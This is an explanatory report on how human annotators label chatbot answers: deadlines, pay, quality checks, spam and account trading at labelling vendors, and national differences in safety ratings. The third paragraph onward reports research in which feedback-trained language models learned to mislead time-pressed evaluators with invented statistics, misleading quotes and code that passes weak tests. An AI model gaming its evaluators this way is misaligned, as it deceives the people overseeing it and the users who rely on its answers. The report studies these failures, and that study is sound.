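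People can reward length even without a deadline. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a reward model on votes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where people vote in their own time. A language model trained with that reward model wrote longer but worse answers.

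### Evaluators with three minutes

Wen and colleagues also ran the most detailed experiment on people judging answers under a time limit. They hired 35 experienced readers through Upwork, all native English speakers. Each task showed a passage, a question with two possible answers, and a language model's argument for one of them. The readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. A separate group of ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it.

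The researchers compared answers from models before and after feedback training. They used 250 questions for each kind of task and did not tell evaluators which model had written each answer.

| Task and source of the training reward | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, from judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
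| Reading, from general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, from two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Feedback training made the models more persuasive but barely more accurate. After one version of the training, people judging answers to the reading questions did worse than chance. Laziness is an unlikely explanation, because a correct decision on a reading question paid $3 and a wrong one paid $1.50. People also spent slightly longer on programs the models wrote after training (558 seconds) than on those written before it (540 seconds).

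Lack of time better explains the errors on the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would read only a fifth of a passage in three minutes, even without reading the model's argument. The evaluators used all the time they had. Groups of three to five people had originally established the correct answers without a time limit.

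An evaluator who can't finish the passage has to rely on the model's argument, and the trained models had become good at arguing. Their arguments used made-up evidence or misleading fragments of the passage, and contradicted themselves less often. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented. On the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests evaluators tried.

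But Wen and colleagues gave everyone the same time limit for each kind of task, so they could not measure how many of these errors more time would have prevented. It probably would not have prevented them all. The reward behind the 58.5% error rate imitated judgments from people whom other researchers had told to do their best with no time limit, and it still had weaknesses that a model could learn to exploit.

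### More time helps with some judgments

A company might argue that longer deadlines would raise its costs without improving its labels. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) offers some support. The study first gave people 60 seconds to answer questions about a passage. When those who also had to read arguments for the answers complained about having too little time, the study raised the limit to 90 seconds and later to 120. Accuracy rose only slightly, and the improvement was clearest among people who saw the passage alone.

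That last result suggests that longer deadlines may improve preference labels less than hoped. People comparing chatbot answers are nearly always reading persuasive text, which makes them more like the group that gained less. However, the longest limit in this pilot was only two minutes. That may have been enough time to read the arguments but not to check them, so the result is weak evidence about what an annotator would do with seven minutes.

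*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), a more recent experiment with nearly 400 people, did find a clear benefit from having enough time. It gave some participants enough time and others too little, and varied when they could use a language model. Those with enough time were better at evaluating sources, including whether a source was relevant, what position it took and how far to trust it. Annotators need similar skills to check a chatbot's claims.

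Extra time did not make people reliable. Among participants with enough time, those without a language model scored 44.3% on judging trustworthiness, and those who could use one throughout scored 34.0%. The paper advises caution about this difference because the effect was modest. Still, it suggests that annotators who spend extra time asking a chatbot about the answers may lose some of the benefit.

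Time pressure may affect opinions less than it affects factual checks. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) collected views on fairness from Mechanical Turk workers, some with a timer and some without, and the two sets of answers were similar. Adding or removing the timed answers changed the majority view on 62 of 1,500 pairs of sentences when workers gave their own opinion, and on 55 when they guessed what the average American would think. Some majorities would have changed anyway because the number of voters changed. These results are evidence about haste only if the timer hurried people, and researchers also use timers to stop participants from answering too fast.

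Haste may change the kind of mistake people make when they assign safety labels. In *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), Flanagan and colleagues asked people whether someone had broken a rule. People who had to answer within four seconds gave more weight to the rule's purpose, while those who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on its wording.

Suppose the rule is "Do not offer financial advice", and a chatbot tells a pensioner not to send her savings to a caller who promises to double them. The answer breaks the rule's wording but not its likely purpose, which is to protect users from bad advice. Hurried annotators might mark it acceptable, while slower ones might mark it as a violation. In that case, more time would make the labels more literal, and only the client can say whether more literal labels are better. The experiment's time limits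 were far shorter than any deadline a rater has described, and the people who waited had to write a short justification, which may have drawn their attention to the rule's wording.

The case for more time is therefore strongest when an annotator could look up the answer but the deadline is too short to do so. This fits Ho and colleagues' finding that extra time improves the work only on some tasks.

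Companies can also change the task so that people have to read. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, annotators who chose an answer and marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than those who just chose an answer. An annotator who had read only the first line would struggle to mark passages convincingly, but companies could not tell from the marks whether the annotator had checked any facts.

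### Measuring haste in real labelling work

A company could test the effect of time pressure by giving similar annotators the same pairs of answers with different deadlines. If a shorter deadline moved choices towards an even split, the errors would be mostly random. If it moved choices towards long or confident answers, the annotators would be taking the same shortcut. An outsourcing firm with an output target could run the test on a few hundred pairs in an afternoon.

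Existing data can't replace such a test. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* notes that standard preference datasets don't record how long each choice took, although this would be easy to do. The paper proposes using response times to estimate how strongly people prefer an answer, since a quick choice is often an easy one. Deadlines would complicate this, because an annotator who picks the longer answer in 20 seconds to save time could look like someone with a strong preference.

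## Does quality control correct mistakes or enforce agreement?

Rushed and careless labels can harm a model only if they get past the checks made before training. Those checks nearly always compare one person's answer with someone else's. This finds mistakes when a question has a known answer, but when the answer is a matter of judgment, it may only find people who disagree with the checker.

### The usual checks

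Many projects begin with an entry test, in which applicants label sample items and the client keeps those who do well. During the work, the vendor mixes in test questions. Annotators shouldn't be able to recognise these, because anyone who can will take care over them and rush the rest. Reviewers may then check the finished labels and send some back, and annotators sometimes aren't paid for the returned work, as on Remotasks. Annotators who keep scoring badly lose the work. The company can also collect several labels for each item and use the majority label, but this multiplies the cost.

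All of these checks need a right answer, and for preference labels people have to supply it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes how Scale AI handled this for OpenAI. A few trusted annotators learned the task from OpenAI's description and labelled a large number of items. Items on which several of them agreed became test questions for the freelancers who did most of the labelling. Scale AI kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability, used it to decide how often to test them, and dropped those who did badly.

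Scale AI only sometimes also compared the work with labels from OpenAI's researchers. Freelancers therefore kept their jobs mainly by agreeing with the trusted annotators, who could have misunderstood what OpenAI wanted. The items those annotators agreed on were probably easier, so a freelancer could pass the tests and still do poorly on close comparisons.

### An early project that rewarded copying

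In the 2019 project, OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-2 model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Annotators read four summaries and picked the best one. The model learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. At least two of three annotators preferred the model's summary to a human-written one for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles.

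This may partly have been OpenAI's fault. Its instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made only claims that the source supported. For the untrained model, the figure was six out of 30 on both.

Ziegler and colleagues don't think accuracy explains why annotators preferred copied sentences to human summaries. They point out that checking for copying is very easy, so annotators who mainly did that could work quickly. If they are right, the annotators took the same shortcut and the test questions did not catch it. OpenAI had also asked for labels very quickly, because it was feeding them into training as they arrived. By the time Scale AI identified a poor annotator, the reward model might already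 have learned from that person's labels.

The agreement rates also suggest a shared habit. On Reddit summaries, annotators chose the same summary as a researcher 38% of the time, and the same one as each other 46% of the time. Researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time, and random guesses would agree 25% of the time. If annotators had simply made more random errors than the researchers, they would have matched the researchers more often than each other. That did happen on another task, choosing the happiest continuation of a story, where the figures were 44% and 38%. On summaries it was the other way round, although the researchers' figures have margins of five points, so this could be chance. (The paper's main text attributes some of these percentages differently. The ones here come from the fuller table in its appendix.)

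### Hourly pay, training and a chat room

OpenAI treated annotators very differently in its next summarisation project. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports that OpenAI hired them through Upwork and the labelling companies Scale AI and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour regardless of how many comparisons they finished. New annotators began with paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who reached a minimum speed and a minimum rate of agreement with the researchers.

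After training, between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show people where they had differed from others. Annotators could discuss hard cases in a chat room, at office hours or occasionally on a video call. OpenAI also changed the task so that annotators had to write down what they took each summary to mean, without seeing the original post, before comparing two summaries. This exposed ambiguities that they might have missed after reading the post. The researchers kept good annotators throughout the project and fired those who performed worst.

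Annotators in this project chose between two summaries instead of four, so guessing would produce much more agreement. Kappa makes the two projects easier to compare:

| Who agreed on Reddit summaries | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with each other | 61% (kappa 0.48) | 73% (kappa 0.46) |
| Annotators with researchers | 38% (kappa 0.17) | 77% (kappa 0.54) |
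| Annotators with each other | 46% (kappa 0.28) | 72% (kappa 0.44) |

The researchers agreed with each other about as often as before, so the judgments had probably not become much easier. But the annotators agreed with the researchers much more often. The 77% figure comes from the comparisons that researchers had labelled most often. Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73% agreement across all the labels used for training, which is still a large improvement.

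It is impossible to say how much of this improvement came from hourly pay, because OpenAI also changed the training, feedback, recruitment, labelling website and number of options, and sent out work in large batches instead of a continuous stream. Stiennon and colleagues credit the batches and their close contact with annotators. That is plausible, but they didn't test either one separately.

The researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Some of that increase must have come from people noticing something they had missed. Some may also have come from one researcher giving way to another on a matter of taste, and the agreement rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

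### Who passed the test for InstructGPT

For InstructGPT, OpenAI set a more demanding entry test. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. Ouyang and colleagues used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with the researchers on the flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written replies. For rankings, 75% is a high cutoff. Researchers on the summary project agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so some of them might have failed a similar test.

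The contractors who passed the screening seem to have been content. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 17 (89%) agreed that their pay was fair and the other two were neutral. All 19 said the instructions were clear. But the survey was voluntary, fewer than half of the contractors answered it, and only those who had passed the screening were eligible. Remotasks workers in Cagayan de Oro would probably have answered differently.

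Some Filipino annotators therefore worked on projects with much better conditions than those the Post described. In the summary project, about six of the 21 people surveyed (30%) gave their nationality as Filipino. About four did in the InstructGPT survey, which makes at most about ten people, since some may have answered both. The surveys were anonymous, so nobody can match respondents to their labels or find out whether Filipinos agreed with the researchers more or less often than their American colleagues did.

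Such small surveys are easy to overinterpret. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) describe OpenAI's annotators as predominantly Filipino and Bangladeshi, and say the two groups make up 50% of its crowd workers. These claims probably come from the InstructGPT survey, in which about eight people came from those two countries. That survey gives almost no information about whom OpenAI has hired since.

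### Why a vote of three gained only five points

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. On a subset with enough labels, they checked what a majority vote would add. Single labels matched the researchers 72% of the time. If annotators' errors were independent and the researchers were always right, a majority of three would match about 81% of the time (0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28). The actual figure was 77%. (The 77% in the table above is for single labels on a different set of comparisons.)

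One possible explanation is that annotators made the same mistakes. Three people may all believe a summary that sounds convincing but gets the post wrong. Another is that the researchers also made mistakes, because even a correct label won't match the label of a researcher who has misread the post.

Annotators would agree with each other at different rates under these explanations. Suppose first that the researchers were always right, but that annotators all made the same choice on some share of the items and chose independently on the rest. That share would have to be about 44% to bring the vote down to 77%, and annotators would then agree with each other 77% of the time.

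Now suppose that researchers also made errors, and that all errors were independent. If each researcher is right with probability r, two of them agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². For this to equal 73%, r has to be about 84%. Annotators who match such researchers 72% of the time must be right about 82% of the time.

| Assumption | Annotators agree with each other | Majority of three matches a researcher |
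|---|---|---|
| Researchers always right, independent errors | 60% | 81% |
| Researchers always right, annotators choose alike on 44% of items | 77% | 77% |
| Researchers also make errors, all independent | 71% | 78% |
| Reported by Stiennon and colleagues | 72% | 77% |

Errors by the researchers fit the reported figures better than shared errors among annotators do. This is not conclusive, because the figures come from different subsets of the data and have margins of error of a few points. Both kinds of error could also be present. But if the researchers did make errors at this rate, the majority vote would be right about 92% of the time, even though it matched a given researcher only 78% of the time.

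The calculation assumes, however, that researchers and annotators reach their answers independently. These annotators had spent their training learning what the researchers preferred. If they also picked up a bad habit from the researchers, both groups would make the same mistake, and the agreement rate would count it as correct.

### Paid spam on a project for Google

OpenAI's researchers dealt directly with a fairly small group of annotators. Quality control is much harder when a vendor has to hire thousands of people quickly. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a June 2025 investigation by the business magazine Inc. into Scale AI's work for Google. Inc. obtained internal documents about the Bulba Experts programme, for which Scale AI was supposed to recruit specialists. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with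 what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and text generated by ChatGPT.

By this account, the checks failed at almost every stage. Clients asked for people with particular degrees, but a former manager who reviewed work on Remotasks said nobody verified the degrees. The manager also said there weren't enough staff to track down people who submitted "garbage", and that a team that assigned workers once sent 800 spammers to the manager's project. Many spammers were paid anyway, and some whom Scale AI caught came back by disguising their location.

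Scale AI told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. The claim about safeguards could be true even if Scale paid for a lot of spam, since later reviews can remove work that earlier ones accepted. Former workers' accounts are good evidence that the early checks failed, but not of how much spam reached Google's models.

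Landymore's account does not link the spam to the Philippines. Contributors came through Remotasks and Outlier, both of which have recruited Filipinos, but Scale AI's memos instructed staff to reject or remove workers from countries including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Excluding a whole country removes careful workers along with spammers, and does little to stop a spammer who can pretend to be somewhere else.

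Reporting by the Post and Inc., taken together, suggests that Scale AI's checks made errors in both directions. Some Filipinos said they lost pay for work they had finished properly, while people on the Google project kept their pay for gibberish. Stricter checks would catch more bad work but probably also reject more good work. To reduce both errors, a company needs better evidence about each label, which usually means paying reviewers to spend more time.

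Test questions also depend on secrecy, and Scale AI has a poor record of keeping its files secret. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes a Business Insider investigation that found 85 project documents that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. The documents contained instructions and training data for clients including Google and Meta. A dishonest contractor could have used such files to find out what reviewers wanted without learning to do the work.

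### Annotators who ask a chatbot

Supervisors on the Google project received so much machine-written text that Scale AI advised them to use ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect it. OpenAI has apparently had the same problem more recently. Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) used leaked documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reported that several contractors doing this kind of work lost their jobs for using AI tools. The agencies that manage them have more than 10,000 contractors in total and audit staff for such shortcuts. These reports show that some annotators use chatbots to do their work, but not how many.

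Software that detects AI-written text is of little use for preference labels, because an annotator who pastes two answers into a chatbot and clicks on its choice leaves no text to examine. Test questions may not help either, since a good chatbot will pass most of them and might well pass more than a tired person would.

Annotators' secret use of the same chatbot doesn't necessarily make the labels worse. Suppose three annotators vote on each label, and each would pick the better answer 72% of the time working alone. If two of them copy the same chatbot, the majority always matches the chatbot's choice. If the chatbot is also right 72% of the time, the vote is no more accurate than a single annotator, whereas three independent annotators would reach 81%. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the vote is also right 90% of the time.

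Even in the second case, the client has paid the much higher price of human labels for AI feedback, and it believes that three people checked each item when in effect one program did. If the chatbot favours long or confident answers, the labels will too, and the high agreement rate will make the data look unusually reliable.

Pay and deadlines probably affect how tempting it is for annotators to use a chatbot instead of reading the answers themselves. An annotator who gets five minutes to read an essay-length answer, or a few cents to compare two, has a reason to do so. But specialists on high rates may have the most to gain, so better pay alone might not stop it.

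### Accounts that change hands

An entry test assesses the person who took it, who may not be the person doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as buyers and sellers in the black market for accounts on AI training platforms. One seller claimed to be offering verified Outlier accounts registered in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. When the reporters advertised for someone to work on an account, all but one of the people who replied were from Kenya.

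A label from a "Filipino" account may therefore come from Nairobi. The reporters also say that Filipinos, among others, could benefit from buying a Western account because Outlier's pay depends on the country, but they don't estimate how many buy one.

The trade also undermines checks that have nothing to do with nationality. If several people share an account, as families sometimes do, its score on test questions is an average of their work, and the client may ban a careful person for a relative's mistakes. One organiser may also run many accounts. One man told the reporters that he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Three labels from three such accounts might all come from the same person, which would make a majority vote worthless.

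Those 40 blocked accounts are also some evidence that Outlier's checks work. The company told AlgorithmWatch that contributors must verify their identity before starting and that it monitors behaviour in real time for signs of fraud. An American student in Germany who worked for Outlier said the company had begun banning many more people.

Stricter checks mean more surveillance, beyond the counting of idle minutes at Appen. In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report, the complaints describe up to 19 trackers that record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. A research collective found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole work session. Outlier also requires identity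 documents and a video of the worker's face, and allegedly repeats these checks without explanation.

*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators have not found any wrongdoing. A recording like this could show that someone pasted in a chatbot's answer or that a different person had taken over the keyboard, but not whether an honest annotator chose the better answer. The complaints rely on European law, so they may not change anything for annotators in the Philippines even if they succeed.

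### Screening out a different opinion

Spam and account trading are reasons for more quality control, but researchers who value disagreement among annotators worry about its effects even when it works. A test that selects annotators for agreeing with the researchers running it will raise agreement, whether the people it rejects are careless or just see things differently.

Part of the increase is luck. Suppose every applicant would agree with the researchers 73% of the time in the long run, and the client keeps those who score at least 75% on a 20-question test. About 54% of applicants pass, with an average score of 80%. In later work they fall back to 73%, so the test has not improved agreement. A company should therefore measure agreement again on new items, as OpenAI did in the summary project.

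The rest of the increase may come from excluding applicants with a different point of view. Suppose 15 of the 20 questions are about facts and five are about manners. On the manners questions, the researchers prefer a casual reply in Filipino to one that includes the respectful "po". Half the applicants share this preference and half have the opposite one. All the applicants are equally careful and match the researchers on 90% of the factual questions. On manners, those who share the researchers' preference match them 90% of the time, and the others match them 10% of the time.

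With a pass mark of 15, 99% of the first group pass but only 37% of the second. The applicants were evenly split, but 73% of those hired prefer the breezy reply. Allowing for slips, about 68% of their labels will favour it, and the reward model will learn a score gap of about 0.76, compared with zero if all the applicants had done the labelling. No annotator in this example has made more mistakes than any other. The example doesn't show whether Filipino annotators differ from an American client on such questions, but if they do, an ordinary entry test could hide it.

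The InstructGPT project provides some evidence that screening need not increase agreement among annotators. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of contractors from the same vendors without giving them the entry test. These contractors agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for those who had passed the test, and both groups preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate. The screened group may have agreed less because OpenAI also looked for people who were sensitive to different groups' preferences, which could have brought in more varied judgments. The two groups may also have compared different sets of answers.

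The summary project is another reason to be careful about whom to discard. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the labels of annotators who agreed with the researchers less often, the reward model did not improve. If those annotators had mainly been careless, removing their labels should have helped, unless losing so much data cancelled out the benefit. The researchers had already fired the worst performers, so the result applies to annotators who disagreed with them somewhat, not to spammers. Within that group, disagreement was a poor guide to whether an annotator's labels were useful.

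Instructions can enforce agreement more thoroughly than a test can. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came partly from their instructions to contractors to reward "epistemic humility", or admitting uncertainty. Contractors who followed these instructions may have rewarded answers that hedged too much, and the reward model learned to do the same. A contractor who thought it was safe to predict that the pumpkin would smash would have risked being marked down for it.

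This resembles the conformity that Miceli and Posada describe in Latin America. But OpenAI's contractors had far better terms, which suggests that fear of losing income isn't the only cause. People who take pride in following instructions well will also reproduce the flaws in those instructions.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their model reflects the researchers' preferences as well as the contractors'. They add that the contractors' choices depended on the instructions, on who gave them, and on being paid. If annotators stand in for the designers, in Coyne's terms, then pulling them towards the researchers' standard corrects mistakes. But it distorts the feedback if the company then presents the result as what people in general prefer, or if annotators know something the researchers don't, such as how a Filipino grandmother would take a missing "po".

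Whether quality control corrects mistakes depends a lot on whether annotators can question judgments and instructions as well as receive corrections. OpenAI's contractors on the later projects could question a judgment in the chat room, and Ouyang and colleagues changed instructions that turned out to be confusing or inconsistent. Raising such questions would have been riskier on Remotasks, where Joseph was locked out after complaining about pay.

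The 2019 project had no such channel when a programming error reversed the reward one night, and the model learned to write whatever annotators would rate worst. The instructions told annotators to reject sexually explicit text, so the model was soon producing nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. It would let any annotator halt a training run that had gone wrong.

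## Do Filipino annotators judge differently from annotators elsewhere?

It is hard to say whether Filipino annotators as a group judge differently from annotators elsewhere, because nobody seems to have published a study that gave both groups the same pairs of chatbot answers and compared their choices. The anonymous survey by Ouyang and colleagues can't fill that gap. The nearest evidence comes from ratings of offensive or unsafe text, mostly by people in other countries, and from one survey that included 220 Filipinos. This evidence suggests that judgments vary by country, but vary far more among people in the same country.

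### Four possible sources of difference

People may expect Filipino annotators to label differently because of their English, their ideas about politeness and offence, their religious and political views, or habits they learned in customer service. The prompts that follow are illustrations that nobody has tested on annotators.

If a user asks for a sign saying the office toilet is out of order, one answer might say "comfort room", an everyday term in the Philippines, and another might say "restroom". An annotator in Manila might find both natural, while one in Ohio might mark "comfort room" as a mistake. Researchers have looked for signs that annotators' English affects chatbots' vocabulary, but they haven't isolated the effect of Filipino annotators.

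Annotators' ideas about politeness could affect which answer they prefer when, for example, a user wants help turning down an aunt who has asked to borrow money again. One answer might be a friendly but plain no, while another apologises, gives a reason and offers a different kind of help. An annotator who thinks a plain no is rude to an older relative will choose the second answer, and one who thinks excuses are dishonest will choose the first. People hold both views in the Philippines and elsewhere, so any national difference would be in the share of people who hold each one. Several studies have compared how easily people in different countries take offence, but they did not test politeness towards relatives.

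Suppose a user asks whether President Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs made the Philippines safer. One answer opens with the thousands of killings and the other with official claims that crime fell. Filipino annotators might well disagree with each other about which answer is better more than Americans would, because more of them have a stake in the question. There is good evidence that people in different regions disagree about comments on religion and sexuality, but none of it is specific to Filipinos.

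Call centre experience may also affect which answers annotators prefer. For example, a user writes, "My flight was cancelled. Can I get a refund?" One answer apologises, sympathises and thanks the user for their patience before explaining the rules. The other starts with "Yes". An annotator who spent years in a call centre, where a supervisor might mark them down for leaving out the apology, may prefer the first. It is plausible that many Filipino annotators have this preference, since freelancers in the country often have outsourcing experience. But the habit would come from the job, so former call centre staff in India or Ohio might have it too. An outsourcing firm could check by comparing the choices of staff who have worked on the phones with those of staff who haven't.

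A client can explain how to handle "comfort room" in one line of instructions, and perhaps the apology too. Disagreements about the drug war are harder to resolve with instructions, and a client who wants to know what users think may not want to resolve them.

### Safety ratings in India and the United States

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a well-known comparison of safety ratings, used 93 annotators in India and 80 in the United States, but none in the Philippines. The annotators rated 990 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings on 24 safety questions, whereas most projects collect three to five.

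*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) measured how much pairs of raters disagreed on these conversations. Its figures imply that two American raters typically differed on about one of the 24 questions, and two Indian raters on just over two.

How the researchers recruited their raters may explain part of this gap. They drew on two pools in each country. Indian raters disagreed with each other on about 1.6 questions in one pool and about 2.9 in the other, a gap as wide as the one between the countries. The Indian pool with less disagreement had almost the same amount as the American pool with more. One of the Indian pools contained only 12 people, and across both countries the difference between pools was not statistically significant. Still, if a company compared Filipinos from an outsourcing firm with Americans from a website,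 any difference it found might come from recruitment rather than nationality.

Nineteen raters also repeated the task after four months, and 11 of them contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, including one who did so 3,199 times. Some of the disagreement between any two annotators is therefore noise that would remain even if they shared the same upbringing and opinions.

### Offensive comments in 21 countries

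*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), the broadest study of offensiveness, also left out the Philippines. It recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, including Vietnam and Singapore, all of whom said they read and wrote English well. Each person rated 40 social media comments in English on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The study deliberately included many comments that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

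Comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation divided the regions most. One asked whether growing American support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changed God's law. Most annotators found it offensive in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America, and India and Singapore, but not in Western Europe, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa or East Asia. This split would be hard to predict from how religious each region is.

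The main analysis is in a companion paper, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024). On a scale where 4 means extremely offensive, average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and East Asia to 1.19 in the Arab countries. These regional differences remained when the researchers accounted for age, gender or social status. But differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variation in ratings, while country explained 2.9% and region 0.7%.

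Those percentages can be illustrated with two countries, one where people are unusually quick to take offence and one where they are unusually slow, each one standard deviation from the average country. A random person from the first would be more easily offended than a random person from the second only about two times in three, assuming that people's tendencies follow a bell curve. A company that chose annotators by nationality to get a particular kind of judgment would often not get it.

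Questions about personal values may be more useful. The researchers' questionnaire scored each participant on "care", or concern about physical and emotional harm. People who scored a point higher than their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The country's average care score had no statistically significant effect. Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion about hate speech in *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual* (2018).

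### Chatbot answers rated by people from 75 countries

Ratings of offensive comments are most similar to safety labels. For preference labels, the best international data is in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models about subjects of their choice. Participants saw up to four answers to their opening prompt and scored each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They were given no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so the scores are personal opinions.

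Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, with scores that averaged 54 and spread widely on both sides. This suggests that annotators from different backgrounds might disagree more about which answer to a moral question is better than about which answer is clearer.

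PRISM can't show how Filipinos compare with anyone else. The main results group people by region of birth, so any Filipinos are combined with people from other countries. Each participant also scored answers to their own prompts, so if people in one region gave lower scores, they might have been stricter or asked harder questions.

### A reanalysis of eight datasets

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo put these studies on a common scale in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026). They looked for safety datasets that recorded both where raters came from and details such as age and gender, and found only eight. They grouped countries into "cultural zones" using an international survey of values, then calculated how much of the difference between raters the zones could explain.

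One of the eight has a sizeable Filipino sample, drawn from a survey of Facebook users reported in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021).

| Data | Who judged what | Filipinos | Difference between raters explained by cultural zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 173 people in India and the US, chatbot conversations | None recruited in the Philippines | 7.6% |
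| D3CODE | 4,309 people in 21 countries, social media comments | None recruited in the Philippines | 5.2% |
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries, their own chatbot conversations | Not separated in the main results | 1.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1,696 people in eight countries, 66 kinds of harmful content | 220 | 3.3% |

The average across the eight datasets was about 5%, roughly the same as for age, gender and ethnicity combined. In six of the eight, zones still improved the predictions after the researchers accounted for those characteristics, so culture has a small effect of its own.

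A small average effect can hide large effects on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four broad groups and looked for items that only one group would consider unsafe. Such items made up about 10% of most of the datasets. One was an angry comment telling the Roman Catholic Church to "wise up". None of the eight raters from more secular countries called it harmful, while all five from one group of more traditional countries did. A company that hired raters only in the secular countries would have labelled the comment safe.

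The 10% figure may well be too high, because the method accepts groups of as few as three raters. If opinion on a comment were evenly split in every country, two groups of three people would meet the researchers' criterion about 22% of the time by chance. Chance matters less for comments that nearly everyone sees the same way, but some of these datasets include divisive comments by design. With a stricter cut-off, the figure fell to about 3%.

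### What 220 Filipinos thought was harmful

Jiang and colleagues surveyed Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. The Philippine version was in Filipino. Participants imagined seeing a post that broke a rule, such as one calling people from a certain country insects. They said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. Each person answered for 33 of 66 kinds of rule-breaking content, and the researchers used the amounts to rank all 66 in each country.

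Of the eight countries' rankings, the Filipino one was on average the closest to the others, with a mean correlation of about 0.82 (1 would mean the same order). Its correlation was 0.89 with India's ranking, 0.84 with the American one, and lowest with Vietnam's, at 0.76. By comparison, the American and Vietnamese rankings had a correlation of 0.65.

Some categories still differed greatly. The table gives the middle rank of the items in each, where 1 is the most severe and 66 the least.

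| Category | Philippines | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable groups, such as child abuse | 9 | 5.5 | 13 |
| Financial harm | 15.5 | 15.5 | 16 |
| Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism | 18 | 27 | 20 |
| Sexual content | 32 | 32 | 30.5 |
| Regulated goods, such as drugs | 35.5 | 42 | 31 |
| Violence, such as images of mutilated bodies | 46 | 23 | 43 |

Filipino and American ranks differed most on violence. The middle rank was between 40 and 43 in five of the other six countries and 27 in Brazil, so it is more accurate to call Americans and Brazilians unusually strict about violent images than to call Filipinos unusually tolerant. Filipino and American ranks for sexual content were the same, though some might expect a largely Catholic country to be stricter.

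These results are useful but limited. Only about 100 people in each country rated each kind of content, so even two samples of Filipinos would have produced somewhat different rankings. The participants were Facebook users, not annotators following a client's rules. They also judged broad kinds of content, and two people who agree that hate speech is serious can still disagree about whether a particular joke is hate speech.

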